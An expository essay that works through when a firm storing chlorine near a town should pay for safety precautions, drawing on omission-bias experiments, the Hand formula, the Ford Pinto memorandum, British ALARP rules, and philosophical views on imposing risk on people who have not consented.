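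The objection is stronger against a duty to seek out people to save than against a duty to help in emergencies one happens to meet, because most people meet very few. Singer would answer that distance makes no moral difference and that charities can offer a well-off person as many chances to save a life as she can pay for. If he is right, the objection remains serious for individuals. The chlorine firm still can't rely on it, because the tank is its own.

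### Experiments on omission bias

Psychologists have found that people tend to judge harm from inaction less severely than equal harm from action, a tendency they call omission bias. The best-known evidence comes from *Reluctance to vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 1990). Ritov and Baron told 53 American undergraduates about a disease that kills 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it but kills some children through side effects. They then asked for the highest death rate from side effects that the government should tolerate in a compulsory programme. Any rate below 10 in 10,000 would save lives overall, but only 9 percent of the students answered 9 or 10. Another 57 percent answered between 1 and 8, and 23 percent would tolerate no deaths.

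Some of these students may have disliked compulsion, so the second experiment asked 28 students both about a law requiring vaccination and about vaccinating a child of their own. After the researchers dropped four who had misunderstood the task, the students accepted, on average, up to about 5.5 deaths from the vaccine in 10,000 for their own child and slightly more for the law. They accepted more deaths, about 7 in 10,000 vaccinated children, when the vaccine had no side effects but sometimes failed to prevent the disease.

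The students also became more reluctant to vaccinate when they learned that some unidentifiable children were especially vulnerable to the vaccine, although the overall risk was unchanged. Learning that some children were especially vulnerable to the flu had no such effect. In the last experiment, 40 students said how deadly the flu would have to be before they vaccinated. If the vaccine killed 10 in 100,000 children, the average answer was 2,584 in 100,000. A few extreme answers can inflate an average, but even when the vaccine killed 1,000, the students would vaccinate only if the flu killed more than ten times as many.

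Connolly and Reb challenged this line of research in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* (2003). They argued, among other things, that people find it hard to balance probabilities in this way and that researchers would learn more by offering a simple choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating. Asch, Baron and colleagues surveyed real decisions in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, but the 200 people they sent the survey to may not have been typical parents, because they subscribed to a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine.

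Later work avoided vaccines. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated a classic experiment by Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) with 313 Americans recruited online. In one story, a tennis player knows that a salad dressing will make his opponent ill. He either recommends it or says nothing while the opponent orders it. Across this story and another, participants rated harmful actions as more immoral than harmful inaction by a little under half a standard deviation, a moderate difference. Each participant read only one version, so the difference did not depend on comparing the two side by side.

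The meta-analysis *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021) combined 21 samples and found an average effect of almost the same size, 0.45, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was larger for judgments of blame than for decisions. There were some signs that journals had favoured positive results, but the effect remained after most corrections for this. The asymmetry therefore seems fairly well established, although its size is uncertain.

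### Error or sound judgment?

Ritov and Baron think that people who show the bias are applying a useful rule too broadly. Harmful actions usually involve worse intentions than harmful omissions, but that is no reason to prefer the omission when someone knows the consequences of both. They consider a choice between killing five people and letting ten die, all drawn at random from the same population. Everyone in that population is twice as likely to die if the person choosing does nothing, so everyone would want her to act. She might feel worse about killing, but deciding on that basis would put her feelings before other people's lives.

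This argument is very persuasive for a parent, because both risks fall on the same child and nobody is sacrificed for anyone else. It is weaker for a government programme, because the vaccine may kill children who would have survived the disease. When Ritov and Baron told participants that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the flu anyway, the share who accepted the highest death rate rose from 9 to 47 percent. So participants were responding at least partly to who would die, which is reasonable to care about even if it doesn't justify leaving more children to die.

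Some critics say that intuitions about doing and allowing merely reflect how a choice is worded. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between treatments for a disease expected to kill 600. When one option was described as 200 people who "will be saved", 72 percent preferred it to a gamble, but only 22 percent did when the same option was described as 400 who "will die". Frances Kamm, an American philosopher, replies that wording can't explain everything. Suppose a driver is rushing five people to hospital for an antivenom and can arrive in time only by running over someone in the road. All six stand to lose their lives however we describe the case, and it still seems wrong to run that person over.

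The experiments on blame don't settle the dispute either. Jamison and colleagues found that participants also saw harmful actions as more intentional than harmful omissions, and more clearly the cause of the harm. If they really believed this, they weren't mistaken to judge the actions more harshly. *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* (2004) offers evidence that omission bias depends largely on whether someone causes harm directly or indirectly. That distinction is closer to what Woollard thinks matters than a mere dislike of acting would be.

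A firm that leaves out a valve could benefit from this leniency without deserving it. The gas reaches the residents only after a hose fails, so the harm looks indirect and the managers seem only to have failed to act. *The omission strategy* proposes that people choose omissions partly because they expect others to judge them less harshly, and managers who fear blame have the same motive. But being in charge may make managers more inclined to act, since Ritov and Baron report that people in positions of responsibility sometimes favour action.

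Managers can test themselves by imagining that the valve is already installed and someone proposes removing it to save 200,000. If they would refuse, they need a good reason for not installing one now, because either way they would be storing chlorine without a valve beside a town. The test would mislead a bystander, who may decline to buy a valve for a stranger but has no right to remove one already in place.

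## Work out when a precaution is worth its cost

The firm's duty not to harm the residents doesn't settle how much it must spend on their safety. It could always add another valve or a thicker tank, but eventually each improvement would do almost nothing. Economists and courts decide where to stop by comparing the cost of each precaution with the expected loss it removes.

### The threshold probability

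Suppose a precaution costs C and reduces the chance of a loss L from p₀ to p₁. Without it, the expected loss is p₀L. With it, somebody pays C for certain and an expected loss of p₁L remains. The precaution is worth taking if C + p₁L is less than p₀L, which is the same as

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C.

Dividing both sides by L gives the threshold probability, C/L. A precaution is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of harm by more than that.

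To apply the rule to the chlorine store, we have to express deaths and costs in the same unit. At 5 million per life, a release that kills 20 people is a loss of 100 million, so a valve costing 200,000 is worth buying if it lowers the chance of a release by more than 0.2 percentage points. Over its 20 years, the valve lowers that chance by 1.8 percentage points, which is nine times the threshold and reduces the expected loss by 1.8 million. The valve is therefore worth buying even though it will probably never be needed.

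The rule depends on how much danger the precaution removes, which may be much less than the total danger. Suppose a second valve would cut the remaining yearly chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. Over 20 years that is worth 180,000, slightly less than the valve costs. Even this figure assumes that the two valves fail independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is higher than one in a billion, because a single fire or maintenance mistake could disable them all.

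The firm must also pay for upkeep, whose neglect caused the trouble at Festus. It could spend up to 80,000 a year on testing and repairs before the valve's total cost reached 1.8 million. Many analysts would give less weight to benefits in later years. Discounting at 3.5 percent a year would reduce the 1.8 million to about 1.3 million, which would not change the answer.

### What a value per life means

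The figure of 5 million is a value of a statistical life, which is the sum of what many people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If each of 10,000 people would pay 500 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay 5 million to prevent one death on average. This doesn't mean that anyone has agreed to die for 5 million. The valve costs 20 per resident and lowers each resident's risk by 36 in a million over 20 years, which is worth 180 to each of them at the same rate.

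Poorer people pay less for safety because they have less to spend, so a separate figure for each district would give rich districts more protection. Regulators usually avoid this by using one figure for everybody. Researchers also derive the figure from risks that people accept for themselves, for example by taking a dangerous job for higher pay, but the residents have not agreed to the risk they face. Some regulators therefore require decision-makers to spend more than the expected benefit, by a "disproportion factor" that the next section explains.

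### The Hand test

The best-known legal version of the rule comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944, men from a tug adjusted some mooring lines badly while moving barges in the city's crowded wartime harbour, and six barges drifted away. One, the Anna C, hit a tanker. The tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and she sank with her cargo of flour. Two tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Her attendant had left 21 hours before the accident, and the court didn't believe his excuse.

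Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break loose (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner is liable if B is less than P times L. This matches the threshold rule if P is the amount by which the precaution would reduce the probability. The court in effect made that adjustment. It thought an attendant couldn't have stopped the barges from breaking loose, because the men from the tug would have ignored any protest, so the owner recovered the collision damage in full. But the attendant could have prevented the sinking, so the owner had to bear a third of that loss.

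Hand put no numbers into his formula. He also didn't treat the burden as purely financial, since an attendant has to go ashore sometimes and "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court required someone aboard only during daylight working hours and left open the rule for nights. The probability of harm also varies, so an absence that is harmless in a quiet harbour may be careless when a storm is coming.

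The case was about property, and the owner whose care was in question had lost its own barge. That owner already had a selfish reason to be careful, whereas the chlorine firm has much less of one.

### The decider's share

Hand's formula includes the whole loss, whoever suffers it. A purely self-interested decision-maker counts only the fraction s that it expects to bear. The firm bears part of the loss if it pays damages or loses customers after a disaster, or if its managers live in the town. Its private test is (p₀ − p₁) × sL > C, so its private threshold is C/(sL).

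| Share of the loss the firm bears | Private threshold | What the valve is worth to the firm | Does the firm buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.2 percent | 1.8 million | Yes |
| Half | 0.4 percent | 900,000 | Yes |
| A tenth | 2 percent | 180,000 | No |
| A hundredth | 20 percent | 18,000 | No |

A firm that bears a tenth of the loss therefore compares 180,000 with a price of 200,000 and leaves the valve out, even though the valve is worth 1.8 million to everyone combined. If the price fell to 150,000, the firm would buy it without outside pressure. A low share does the most harm with precautions in the middle range, here those costing between 180,000 and 1.8 million, because they are worth taking but the firm won't take them.

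C/(sL) predicts what a selfish firm will do. To judge whether the firm acted well, we should use C/L, since a death is just as bad when somebody else suffers it.

### What liability can and cannot do

Liability is the usual way to raise s. If a court will make the firm pay 5 million for every death, s rises to 1, and the firm buys the valve out of self-interest, even if no official knows that such valves exist. Strict liability makes the firm pay whenever it causes harm, while a negligence rule such as Hand's makes it pay only if it took too little care.

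Neither rule works well against a firm that cannot pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. If the chlorine firm has assets of 10 million, it can lose only a tenth of the 100 million, which could explain its share in the example. Under strict liability, it would buy the valve only if its assets were above about 11.1 million. A large company may even put the store in a small subsidiary to stay below that threshold.

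Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence, because a firm that takes proper care escapes liability. With the valve, our firm would have no chance of losing its assets, so it would buy the valve if its assets exceeded 10 million. The difference is small here, but Shavell's model treats care as effort, and *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches the opposite result for care that costs money. Under negligence, a careful firm also pays nothing for the releases that still occur, an expected loss of 200,000 over 20 years, so it may open more stores than it would if it had to pay.

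Firms with few assets also have little reason to buy liability insurance. If the person with $30,000 insured himself for $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses he would never have to pay. A law can make insurance compulsory, but its effect on safety depends on what insurers can observe. An insurer can check that the store has a valve and charge less for it. It can't easily check that workers test the valve properly, and a fully insured firm has less reason to make them do so. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, concludes that compulsory insurance weakens the incentive to take care when insurers can't see it. So insurance might have led the plant at Festus to install valves but not to check that they closed.

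The law could instead require a minimum level of assets. This shuts out small firms that could cause several million in damage but would willingly pay for the expected harm, which might be only 100,000. A regulator can avoid this problem by ordering the firm to fit a valve, if it knows enough to give the right order. Criminal penalties can also deter managers whose company has no assets left to lose.

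Liability also fails when victims can't show who harmed them. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate this problem from insolvency, though earlier writers had treated the two as one. A chlorine cloud is easy to trace to its tank. But suppose a factory's fumes raise the number of cancer cases in a town from 100 to 110. Each patient has only a 1 in 11 chance of being one of the extra ten, so none of them can show that the factory probably caused the illness. If courts require that proof, even a rich factory pays nothing. Higher damages could make up for injurers who sometimes escape liability, but not when every claim fails or the firm is already bankrupt.

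### When the probability is only a range

The consultant's figure of 1 in 1,000 may be little better than a guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a component with a long, well-documented record, whose failure rate engineers can treat as known, with a new type of component, for which they have only experts' estimates. For the new type, an honest expert may give a range.

The firm can start by working out how likely a release must be for the valve to be worth buying. Because the valve removes nine-tenths of the danger, it is worth buying if the yearly chance of a release without it is above 1 in 9,000. If the consultant puts that chance between 1 in 500 and 1 in 5,000, the firm should buy the valve. If the range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200,000, the valve isn't worth buying. The firm needs a more precise estimate only if the range includes 1 in 9,000.

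Suppose the probability ranges from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. If the two ends are equally likely, the average is about 1 in 2,000, and the valve is worth more than four times its price. The upper end of a wide range like this contributes nearly all of the expected loss, so a manager who picked 1 in 10,000 as a sensible middle figure would be wrong to leave the valve out.

When nobody can say how likely each end of the range is, a cautious rule judges each option by its worst expected result anywhere in the range, which again favours the valve. Another rule compares the biggest mistake the firm could make with each option. Leaving the valve out gives up a net benefit of 1.6 million if the chance is really 1 in 1,000, while buying it wastes about 182,000 if the chance is really 1 in 100,000, so this rule also favours the valve.

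The worst-case rule is easy to abuse, since anyone who wants a precaution can raise the top of the range until the rule supports it. A firm that bears little of the loss may instead look for a consultant who gives low figures. The firm and the residents would do better to agree on who will make the estimate and which rule to apply before either side sees any figures.

### Waiting for more information

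The managers might propose a study before they spend anything. Suppose a year's work would show for certain whether the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, which seem equally likely now, and that the store will close after 20 years in any case. Waiting gives the firm an even chance of saving 200,000, which is worth 100,000, but gives up protection worth about 54,000, mostly during the year of the study. Waiting is therefore better by about 46,000, minus the cost of the study. The advantage disappears if the study takes more than about two years.

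That calculation leaves out who gains and who loses. The firm saves the money, while the residents spend another year beside an unprotected tank. Death is also irreversible. If there is a release during the study, the findings will come too late for the people killed, whereas a firm that buys a needless valve loses 200,000 but can keep operating.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in 1974 that when better information is on its way, an irreversible step has a further disadvantage, because it takes away the chance to act on what we learn. People often cite this idea in favour of precaution, but it can also favour delay, since the firm can't get back most of what it spends on a valve. A temporary precaution can resolve this conflict. If keeping the tank nearly empty removed nine-tenths of the danger and cost less than about 45,000 for the year, the firm should do that while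 it waits for the study.

Whoever profits from delay should not control how long it lasts. *Pinto Madness* (1977), a Mother Jones magazine investigation, accused the Ford Motor Company of delaying a US fuel-tank safety standard for eight years. According to the article, Ford raised one objection at a time, and each led the regulator to do more research. But Ford had publicly supported an early, milder version of the rule for rear-end crashes. Regulators eventually applied a rear-end standard to 1977 models.

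### The Pinto memorandum

During this dispute, two Ford employees wrote a cost-benefit analysis that became notorious. The popular story is that Ford knew the fuel tank of its small car, the Pinto, could burst into flames when another car hit it from behind, but decided not to fix it because paying victims would cost less than an $11 repair to each car.

The 1973 memorandum estimated that changes to the fuel system would cost $11 for each of 12.5 million cars and light trucks, and would prevent 180 burn deaths and 180 serious burn injuries a year. It valued each death at $200,000, each injury at $67,000 and each of 2,100 burnt vehicles at $700. The benefits came to $49.5 million and the costs to about $137 million.

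They had rounded the value of a death from $200,725, a figure the federal road safety regulator published in 1972. Most of that figure was lost future earnings, so a pensioner's death hardly counted. It measured roughly what the economy lost when someone died, and took little account of what people would pay to stay alive.

The US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life for 2024 was $13.7 million. Prices rose about sevenfold between 1973 and 2024, so the calculation in 2024 money looks like this:

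| | Memorandum, 1973 | With the 2024 value per life |
|---|---|---|
| Cost for 12.5 million vehicles | $137 million | $960 million |
| 180 deaths prevented | $36 million | $2,470 million |
| 180 serious burns prevented | $12 million | $84 million |
| 2,100 vehicles saved | $1.5 million | $10 million |
| Total benefit | $49.5 million | $2,560 million |

The changes now pass easily, with benefits more than two and a half times their cost. Even at 1973 values, the result depended on Ford's assumption of one burn injury for each death. Mother Jones quoted a burn-centre expert who put the ratio at ten to one. With 1,800 injuries instead of 180, the benefits rise to about $158 million, which is also more than the cost. The magazine also objected that a rubber bladder inside the tank would cost only $5.08. That price alone wouldn't have changed the answer, because it lowers the total cost only to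 $63.5 million, which is still more than the benefits Ford estimated.

In 1991 the law professor Gary Schwartz corrected much of the popular story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. Ford had submitted the analysis to the regulator to argue against a proposed rule. It covered vehicles from every manufacturer and dealt with fires after rollovers, whereas the Pinto scandal was about rear-end collisions. It also came about three years after the Pinto went into production, so it could not have influenced the original design.

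The analysis didn't count Ford's legal bills either. It counted the loss to society as a whole, so s was 1 in the terms used above. It went wrong because it used the regulator's own figure for L, which was far too low. The case is therefore a warning that someone who sincerely counts everybody's losses can still reach a bad answer if the value per life is wrong.

Schwartz also rejected the popular death toll. Mother Jones had claimed at least 500 deaths and perhaps 900, but the regulator found 27 between 1970 and mid-1977 in rear-end crashes followed by fire, and didn't establish how many of those people would have survived without the fire. Nearly 20 years after Schwartz's article, a columnist at WardsAuto, a trade publication, was still referring to exploding Pintos, and ran a correction only after a Ford manager pointed out the error. In 1975 and 1976, Pintos made up 1.9 percent of cars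 on American roads and were in 1.9 percent of fatal accidents involving fire. They did somewhat worse than other small cars in fatal rear-end crashes involving fire, and Schwartz thought a court could properly hold Ford liable for that.

We can't tell from the memorandum whether Ford should have changed the Pinto's tank, but we can make a rough calculation. According to Mother Jones, a one-dollar plastic shield kept the tank intact in one of Ford's early crash tests. Fitting it to two million cars would have cost about $2 million. At $200,000 per life, preventing ten of the 27 deaths would have justified that cost, without counting injuries. At today's value of a life, converted to 1973 dollars, preventing one or two deaths would have been enough. The estimate relies on the magazine's price and a single successful test, so it isn't conclusive, but it makes a much stronger case against Ford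 than the famous memorandum does.

In 1978 a California jury finally held Ford liable. It awarded over $2.5 million in compensation to Richard Grimshaw, who was severely burned in a Pinto at the age of 13, and $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million. That left a total of just over $6 million, about three times the cost of buying the one-dollar shield for all two million cars.

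## Set a stricter standard for people who have not agreed

Suppose the store's pipework makes the shut-off valve so much harder to fit that it costs 6 million, but the valve still removes only 1.8 million of expected loss over 20 years. Under the plain threshold, the firm should leave it out. But the residents never agreed to the risk, and most writers on the subject think the test should be stricter for that reason, though they disagree widely about how much.

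### Voluntary and involuntary risk

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits in dollars. He assumed that a society shows which risks it accepts by living with them. He separated voluntary activities, such as skiing and hunting, from involuntary exposures, such as electricity supply, and concluded that people accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones.

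Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reworked Starr's figures and showed how little data lay behind that ratio. His curve for involuntary risks had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Treating driving as involuntary is debatable, and Starr had given natural hazards no benefit, so their place on the graph was arbitrary. When Otway and Cohen left out natural hazards, the risk people accepted rose with about the sixth power of the benefit, compared with a power of 1.8 for voluntary activities. Because the slopes differ so much, the two curves cross, and no single ratio can describe the gap between them.

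Starr's data points could also change a lot depending on the method used. He valued electricity at about $1,000 a year for each American, but Otway and Cohen reached about $100 by another reasonable method. They accepted that people care about controlling a risk and being able to avoid it, but thought it speculative to put a number on how much difference this makes. They also noted that Starr gave warnings about his results that others often left out.

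The main weakness of Starr's method is that people may live with a risk because they have no power to stop it, and better data would not have fixed that. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues instead asked people directly in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). Their participants, 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, and their spouses, judged 30 activities and technologies and thought most of the current risks were too high. Research of this kind also finds that people tend to dread the risks they see as involuntary and to feel they can't control them, so it's hard to say how much of their reaction is about consent.

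Starr's ratio would be a poor guide for the chlorine firm in any case, because it compares levels of risk, not spending. A firm that used it as a disproportion factor would have to pay up to 1.8 billion for the valve's protection.

### Gross disproportion

British law has a much smaller factor, which grew out of a case about a miner named Edwards, who was killed when part of an underground road gave way. The claim against the National Coal Board reached the Court of Appeal in 1949. *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary by the legal charity CASCAIDr, explains that the Coal Mines Act 1911 required owners to secure the roof and sides of every such road. An owner who didn't could escape liability only by proving that securing the road was not "reasonably practicable".

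Lord Justice Asquith explained that the phrase requires the owner to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability only if there is "a gross disproportion between them". This is stricter than Hand's formula. In an American negligence case, the injured person normally has to show that the precaution was worth taking, but here the mine owner had to show that the burden of the precaution far outweighed the risk. The Coal Board lost because it couldn't show this.

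HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* applies the same test to British workplaces today. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", and HSE's inspectors start by presuming that the firm will take the precaution. HSE's example of an obviously justified precaution is spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. The example leaves out the probability of the explosion, and if that were low enough, the spending would no longer be obviously justified.

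The firm must take the precaution unless its cost exceeds D times the expected loss it removes, where D is the disproportion factor. This lowers the threshold probability from C/L to C/(D × L). The valve reduces the chance of a release over 20 years by 1.8 percentage points, so whether the firm must buy it depends on D.

| Disproportion factor | Most the firm must spend | Threshold for a 6 million valve | Must the firm fit it? |
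|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain test) | 1.8 million | 6 percentage points | No |
| 3 | 5.4 million | 2 percentage points | No |
| 10 | 18 million | 0.6 percentage points | Yes |

No court has said how large the factor should be. The usual figures come from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and around 10 for higher ones. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation still repeats these figures in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, issued in October 2025.

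The higher figure fits the chlorine store better. In HSE's example of an explosion at a chemical plant, removing the danger is worth £9,283 over the plant's life. HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely, so it estimates that the company might have to spend at most about £93,000, and it expects the company to justify any smaller factor. The chlorine store is far more dangerous than that plant.

Even at a factor of 3, the firm would have only a weak case for refusing the valve. The valve's cost is 3.3 times its benefit, just above the limit, and HSE warns that estimates for rare accidents can be wrong by a factor of three or more. HSE does not regard such a narrow margin as a compelling reason to refuse unless the firm has already used the most cautious figures. The firm also can't use a calculation to reject what is already good practice at similar sites. Nor can it refuse because of its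 finances, since ONR ignores whether a company can afford a measure.

These factors rise mostly with the size of the risk and don't follow consent very closely. Workers are paid for their jobs and know something about the dangers, yet their factor is 3, while the factor for members of the public facing a low risk is 2.

The legal basis of the test is also less secure than its long use suggests. *Legislation and proportionality*, an article in SHP, a trade magazine for safety professionals, points out that *Edwards* was a compensation claim decided decades before the 1974 Act, which HSE now enforces through the criminal courts. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, notes that the UK's highest court examined the test in 2011. Lord Mance, one of the judges, thought that such a heavy weighting added to the words of the statute, but the regulators have kept using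 the test.

### Limits on the risk itself

A factor of any size still lets a firm expose someone to an enormous risk if the precaution costs enough. British regulators therefore also set limits on the risk to each person, and here they do treat the public differently from workers. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which is still the main guidance, gives these figures for the yearly chance of death:

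| | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Normally unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Between these levels, a risk is tolerable if the firm has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. The stricter upper limit applies to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". HSE therefore tolerates ten times as much risk for workers, far below Starr's factor of a thousand. It still limits the risks that workers can agree to, and medical ethicists also think limits should remain when people consent. *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* defends a ceiling on risks to volunteers in medical research even when they are competent adults who have agreed.

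HSE admits that the upper limits rarely make a difference, because most industries do much better. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died in accidents at work. Each resident's yearly risk from the chlorine store is 2 in a million, one-fiftieth of the public limit. If the 500 people nearest the tank bore all the danger, each would face a yearly risk of 1 in 25,000, which is still within the limit.

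But a release would kill 20 people at once, and HSE has a separate limit for disasters. If a chemical site beside a housing estate could kill 50 or more people in one accident, HSE treats the risk as intolerable when the yearly chance is above 1 in 5,000. Analysts often extend this limit to other accidents by letting the permitted chance fall as the number of deaths rises. On that basis, the limit for 20 deaths is 1 in 2,000. Without the valve, the yearly chance of a release from the store is 1 in 1,000, twice the limit.

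This changes the answer for the 6 million valve. Under HSE's rules, a cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk, so the firm would have to fit the valve, make the store safer another way, such as by keeping less chlorine there, or close the store. HSE describes its limits as guidelines and allows exceptions, but the firm would still have a weak case for arguing about whether the right factor is 3 or 10.

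### What is feasible

Gregory Keating, an American legal philosopher, thinks cost-benefit analysis is the wrong test for grave risks, whatever factor it includes. In *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification* (2003), he defends a standard from American safety statutes that requires firms to reduce significant risks of death or serious injury as far as feasible. A precaution is feasible if the technology exists and the industry can afford it and stay in business. The US Supreme Court read the workplace safety law this way in 1981, when it largely upheld strict limits on cotton dust in textile mills and rejected the industry's argument that the regulator should first have weighed the costs against the benefits.

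Keating's reason is that the losses on the two sides differ in kind. Someone who dies early loses the chance to pursue any aim at all, and no later payment makes up for that. The firm's owners and customers lose money, which they can replace or do without. Enough small savings would eventually outweigh a death if we added them up, but Keating thinks we shouldn't add them up in this way. The residents can't demand perfect safety, because everyone has an interest in being able to carry on useful activities, but they can demand every precaution short of one that would end the activity.

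By this standard, the firm must fit the valve if chlorine stores in general could bear the cost of 300,000 a year. Nobody has to put a money value on a life. But the standard would also require a valve costing 60 million if the industry were rich enough. Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner object in *Against Feasibility Analysis* (2010) that the standard demands too much of profitable industries and too little of struggling ones. A declining industry could leave out a precaution that would save many lives for a modest sum if paying for it would force the industry to close.

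A defender can answer the first half of this objection by saying that the duty covers only significant risks. In a 1980 case about benzene, four Supreme Court justices suggested that a 1 in 1,000 chance of death could well be significant, whereas a 1 in a billion chance from drinking chlorinated water clearly would not be. A resident's risk over the store's 20 years is 1 in 25,000, which lies between these examples, so they don't settle whether it is significant. Keating's view is most convincing when a few people face a high risk. For small risks, what it requires depends almost entirely on where a regulator sets the threshold for significance, and it's difficult to see how anyone could set that threshold sensibly without considering what safety costs.

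### Whose attitude to risk should count

The standards so far treat everyone as equally cautious. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that rational people can differ in how much weight they give to bad outcomes. In her theory, a person facing a risk with one good and one bad possible outcome may weigh the good one by, for example, the square of its probability instead of the probability itself. A 99 percent chance of escaping harm then counts as about 98 percent, so a 1 percent chance of harm matters about twice as much to her as it does to someone who goes by expected loss. With the cube, it matters almost three times as much.

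In *Taking Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), Buchak proposes that someone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. This matches how people ordinarily behave towards acquaintances. We usually think we need an acquaintance's permission to take a chance with their savings, but not to keep the money safe.

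Applied to the chlorine store, Buchak's rule works much like a disproportion factor. The valve is worth 180 to each resident at the standard value per life and now costs 600 per resident. For someone who raises the probability of survival to the power k, the valve is worth about 180 × k, so it passes if k is above 3.3. This slightly overstates her case, because the standard value already includes an average person's caution and only the additional caution of the most careful residents should raise it. Buchak also doesn't say at what value of k caution becomes unreasonable, so her rule supports a factor above 1 but doesn't determine whether it should be 2 or 10.

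Johanna Thoma, who set out a proxy's three options in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, raises another difficulty in her work on machines that make risky choices for people. Someone who uses such a machine once may want it to avoid risk. Its designer, who decides how a million machines behave, can predict the total result quite accurately and will get the best total by maximizing expected value. We therefore need to know whether the machine acts for the user or the designer before we can say what attitude to risk it should have.

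A safety regulator has the same problem. In one town, the valve guards against a small chance of catastrophe, and a cautious person will pay extra for that. Across 1,000 towns, chance largely evens out, so caution gives the regulator little reason to pay more than the expected benefit. But if the regulator is acting for the residents, each of them lives in only one town, and it would be odd to disregard a resident's caution because there are 999 other stores.

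Contractualists hold that an act is permissible only if it complies with principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In *Contractualism and risk preferences*, Scharding (2021) objects that people with different attitudes to risk could reasonably reject the risk limits that some contractualists have proposed. She proposes calculating the population's average risk preference and permitting only risks below it.

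An average can leave most people unprotected. Suppose 9,900 residents would accept a yearly risk of at most 1 in a million, while 100 thrill-seekers would accept 1 in 1,000. The average is about 11 in a million, so the store's risk of 2 in a million would pass, even though 99 percent of the town rejects it. Using the median resident's limit would avoid this result but would still override anyone more cautious. Buchak's rule protects those people better. Unlike Jonker's Vulnerability Veto, neither rule gives extra weight to poverty.

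### How people choose for others

Experiments give little reason to expect people to be more careful when they decide for others than when they decide for themselves. In *Decision Making for Others Involving Risk* (2020), Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu combined 128 results from 71 papers. On average, people took more risk for others, but the difference was very small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and its direction varied between studies.

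In *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion* (2016), Ola Andersson and colleagues had people drawn from the Danish population choose between gambles for real money. Participants took more risk for others than for themselves when losses were possible, but chose the same for both when nobody could lose. The researchers think people mind a loss less when someone else suffers it.

Doctors did the opposite in a study by Peter Ubel and colleagues (2011), *Physicians Recommend Different Treatments for Patients Than They Would Choose for Themselves*. The researchers described two operations for colon cancer with the same cure rate. One caused more deaths, while the other left some patients alive with lasting complications, such as a colostomy. Among doctors who imagined having the cancer, 38 percent chose the deadlier operation, but only 25 percent of those advising a patient recommended it. The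 doctors were more protective of their patients' lives than of their own, though perhaps not of everything else their patients cared about.

Decision-makers may also misjudge what others want. Christopher Hsee and Elke Weber found in *A Fundamental Prediction Error* (1997) that people expected others to be more willing to take risks than they were themselves. A manager who makes the same mistake could sincerely believe the residents are less worried about the tank than he would be in their place.

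None of this closely matches the position of the chlorine firm's managers. Most such experiments involve money or imagined choices, and the person choosing usually gains nothing by exposing someone else, whereas the managers would save 6 million. Their private interest is a much better reason for a strict outside standard than a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation.

### Could the money save more lives elsewhere?

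The valve costs 6 million and is expected to save 0.36 lives, which is nearly 17 million per life saved. A factor of 10 would allow up to 50 million per life. If a road safety programme can save a life for 5 million, the same 6 million would save 1.2 lives there, over three times as many. On these figures, insisting on the valve seems to mean choosing more deaths to uphold a principle about consent.

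Tammy Tengs and John Graham tried to measure this loss for the United States in 1996. They examined 185 life-saving measures, which together cost about $21 billion a year and prevented around 57,000 deaths. They estimated that the same money, spent where it did most good, could have prevented about 60,000 more. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling later objected that many of the environmental rules in their data had never taken effect, so some of the supposed waste had never occurred. The cost of saving a life clearly varies a great deal between programmes, but the size of the total loss is open to dispute.

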